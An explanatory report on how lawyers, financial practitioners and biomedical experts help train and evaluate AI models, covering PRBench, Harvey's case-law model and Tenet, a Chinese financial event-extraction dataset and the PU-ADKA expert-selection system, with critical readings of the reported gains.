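In Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.59 on answers to 101 tasks. The raw agreement between two experts was 79.6%, even though the yes-or-no criteria were meant to be objective.

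### Scores since the release

| Best score | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| At release, hardest half of the tasks | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| At release, all tasks | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| October 2026, all tasks | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led both fields in October 2026, according to Scale Labs. Other developers' models have improved less. In law, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4 out of 100 and the much older GPT-5 scored 49.0, a difference within the margin of error.

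Shorter answers may be part of the reason, since PRBench doesn't adjust for length. GPT-6 Astra's brevity also lowered its unadjusted HealthBench scores. PRBench's tasks and criteria are public, so a developer could train a model on them, though Scale AI keeps some other tasks private to detect this.

Web search had mixed effects. It raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 0.35 to 0.40 on the hardest legal tasks but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.27 to 0.21 on the hardest finance tasks. Akyürek and colleagues think some models relied too heavily on search results and didn't give a cohesive answer. Retrieval helped more in the gastrointestinal bleeding study, perhaps because a few relevant guidelines are easier to use than the open web.

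### Harvey's case-law model

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, worked with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 on a model for researching US case law. OpenAI's *Harvey*, a promotional account, reports that Harvey first tried fine-tuning and retrieval but found them too limited for open-ended legal research. Its lawyers then explained to the developers how such research works. The developers added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to the whole country.

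Lawyers from 10 of the largest law firms compared the custom model's answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. This is the company's claim, and it did not report the number of lawyers or questions, or whether the lawyers knew which model wrote each answer. Winston Weinberg, one of Harvey's founders, said they usually chose the new model because its answers were longer and more complete. The developers used the lawyers' choices to test the model, and nothing in the account suggests that they also trained it on them. The lawyers contributed to the model itself most clearly by explaining the task.

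General models soon caught up with Harvey's early products. Harvey (2025) announced in May that it would also use models from Anthropic and Google. By then, seven models set up for its software outperformed the Harvey system it had first tested a year earlier. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores on the company's own legal test rose from 60% in GPT-4o's generation to 90% in GPT-5's. Neither result is a direct comparison between the case-law model and its successors.

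Harvey also noticed that experts' preferences increasingly depended on tone, style and structure, because more of the models reached the right answer. If so, asking experts to choose between answers becomes less useful for correcting legal mistakes as models improve, since a lawyer comparing two correct memos is mostly judging how they are written.

### Harvey returns to training

In August 2026, Harvey introduced Tenet, its first in-house model. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey had relied on other developers' models for years. Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

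Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 simulated assignments. Each has a short request from a law firm partner, a client's file and an expert rubric averaging about 50 criteria. The model searches the file and writes a document, which an LLM judge scores. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score. The reinforcement learning method is similar to GRPO.

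The table combines figures from Harvey and from Fireworks, the company that helped to train the model.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal assignments, share meeting every criterion | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| Harvey's contract assignments, share meeting every criterion | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
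| PRBench, hardest legal tasks | 36.0% | 36.8% |

These are company claims, and several of the gains are weaker than they first appear. The contracts test has only 50 assignments, so each one is worth two percentage points. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% on APEX Agents without extra training when Harvey ran it in Harvey's own software, which gives the model direct access to the files. More than half of the 15-point gain therefore seems to come from the software. The improvement on PRBench was not statistically significant.

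The first row has a similar problem because Harvey tested Tenet itself but took Kimi K3's score from another company, Vals. Kimi reports that a third tester, Artificial Analysis, got 26.7% from the untrained Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, which is higher than Tenet's own score. Artificial Analysis used different software and a different judge, so its result shows that test conditions can change a score by more than the reported gain, not that training made the model worse.

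Tenet was trained on a mix of synthetic, public and expert-made data, so Harvey's results don't isolate the lawyers' contribution. Measuring it would require a second model trained on machine-written rubrics alone.

### Correcting a model that labels financial announcements

In finance, experts have corrected a prompt used to produce training data for other models. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for document level Chinese financial event extraction*, used language models to label announcements by Chinese listed companies. The models had to find nine kinds of event, such as bankruptcies and frozen shares, and extract details such as names, dates and amounts. The dataset has 19,044 documents.

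Senior practitioners helped write the guidelines. The team then trained candidates from the securities industry and selected 10 whose trial labels completely matched the experts'. Two of them labelled each document in the first set, and a senior expert settled any differences. The team used these 4,000 labelled examples to show the model what to do and to measure its mistakes. People then rewrote the instructions and examples to address those mistakes, and repeated the process. The San Francisco social work team had corrected its prompts in a similar way, but had no reference answers to measure against.

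Most announcements contain none of the nine events, so the team first had to filter them. It compared several ways of doing so.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | $0 | 56.1% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | $0.09 | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | $50 | 85.4% | 76.1% |
| People | $500 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages fit a sample with only 46 relevant documents, of which Qwen missed one and GPT-4o missed 11. Chen and colleagues used the keyword rules and then Qwen, which together cut the cost of the remaining labelling by 86.1%. These figures support the choice of filter but don't measure how much each round of human corrections improved the labels.

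Other financial projects have reserved human checking for test data. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) covers models that look for errors in financial documents. People verified the test questions, but two language models checked the 18,212 training examples. This saves expert time, but any error that both models miss stays in the training data.

### Choosing which specialist to ask

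The experts on a drug development team know different things and charge different fees. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) built PU-ADKA, a system that decides which questions to ask and whom to ask. They then fine-tuned the model on the experts' answers using conventional LoRA.

The system first estimates how well each expert matches each question. It learns from published papers, treating a paper's author as qualified to answer questions drawn from it. Other experts might be qualified too, so it leaves their pairings with those questions unlabelled rather than counting them as mismatches. This is called positive-unlabelled learning, the "PU" in the name.

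It also gives each expert a weight:

weight = (budget left / expert's fee) × (1 − α × number of times already asked)

The weight is higher for cheap experts and those the system has seldom asked, and α sets how quickly it falls with each question an expert receives. Several software agents use the match scores, weights and remaining budget to propose pairs of questions and experts. If they propose two experts for the same question, the better match gets it.

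Suppose there is $1.00 left, α is 0.1 and the system has not yet asked either of two experts. The match scores are invented.

| | Doctor, $0.50 per answer | Researcher, $0.10 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match with question 1, on treating sepsis | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Match with question 2, on immune cells | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weight at the start | 2 | 10 |

If both experts compete for question 1, the doctor gets it and the researcher takes question 2. The two answers cost $0.60, leaving $0.40. The researcher's weight then falls to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and the system can no longer afford the doctor.

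During training, the system learns which choices pay off from this reward:

reward = (improvement in the model × total diversity of the questions) / total fees

A question counts as more diverse the further its meaning is from that of the nearest other question chosen. Suppose the two answers cost $0.60 and improve the model's score by 0.6 points, and the total diversity is 2. The reward is 0.6 × 2 / 0.60 = 2. If the researcher had answered both questions for $0.20 and the score had improved by only 0.3 points, the reward would have been 0.3 × 2 / 0.20 = 3. The system would learn to choose the cheaper plan, although it improves the model half as much. This makes sense if the money saved buys more answers of similar value, but not if only the doctor can answer the questions that matter.

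### What the $100 bought

In the simulation, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from biomedical papers published in 2024. The researchers kept 48,219 questions that Llama 2 7B couldn't answer. They chose this model because its knowledge ended in early 2023. The 20 authors with the most papers stood in for experts, and GPT-4o decided which questions each could answer. Each simulated expert's fee depended on the standing of the journals they had published in.

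The real trial involved one doctor and four PhD-level researchers, specialising in sepsis or cancer. The table shows the share of test questions on which the trained model's answer captured the main point of the reference answer, according to GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method of choosing questions and experts | Simulation | Real experts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Best competing method tested | 11.7% | 12.5% |
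| PU-ADKA | 16.7% | 15.2% |

PU-ADKA came first in both the simulation and the real trial, but the trained model still failed on about 85% of the questions. The real trial included only four competing methods, compared with 18 in the simulation, and left out the one that had done best there.

The budget was less realistic than the experts, because the fees of $0.10 to $0.50 per question were only assumed for the calculation. The experts did the work during their normal paid hours. ClinAlign paid its physicians about $24 an hour on average. At that rate, $0.50 pays for 75 seconds of a physician's time, which might be enough to check an answer but is hardly enough to write one about how a disease works.

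Wu and colleagues present the trial as a study of drug development, but it measured answers to questions about published research, not whether the model helped anyone develop a drug. Retrieval might have worked as well, since the answers were in published papers. The study didn't make that comparison, though retrieval had matched or beaten fine-tuning in several of the medical tests. PU-ADKA would be more useful for experts' unpublished knowledge, which the trial didn't test.

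### How these fields differ from medicine

Finance has the most answers that can be checked against a document or a calculation, but experts still make mistakes with them. In *FinChain* (2025), a test of financial calculations, ten reviewers found errors in 29 of 290 question templates. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reviewed every question on which its LLM judge had marked a model wrong, and sometimes found that the human label was wrong instead. For example, annotators could easily confuse one division's figures with the whole company's. Reviewing only these questions misses errors that the models and the annotators share.

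In law, a reader can check whether a cited case exists and supports the point, but not whether a negotiating strategy is the best one. Similarly, a medical guideline may specify a transfusion threshold but not how to answer a distressed patient. In drug development, researchers can check existing findings against published papers, but they need experiments to test a new idea.

Some errors also take longer to appear than others. A wrong dose can harm a patient within hours, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed for much longer. A badly drafted contract clause may do no damage until the parties have a dispute years later, and a poor choice of drug target may become clear only when a trial fails. The slower the outcome, the more a developer has to rely on how good an answer looks to an expert at the time. Hospitals can sometimes use recorded outcomes, as the San Francisco team did with its risk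 scores. Law firms can use court decisions, but many disputes settle in private.

Confidentiality seems to restrict training more in law than in medicine. The fertility and patient-message projects trained models on thousands of real hospital records and replies. Harvey used no customer data for Tenet, and it used synthetic client files to test whether a model can learn a law firm's accumulated knowledge. Chen and colleagues worked with public announcements, and Wu and colleagues with published papers. A senior lawyer's corrections to a junior colleague's draft would be valuable feedback, but they are in privileged files. Harvey wants to let firms build their own models, which could keep such corrections inside the firm. The firm would still have to ensure that a model trained on one client's files didn't reveal them when used for another client.
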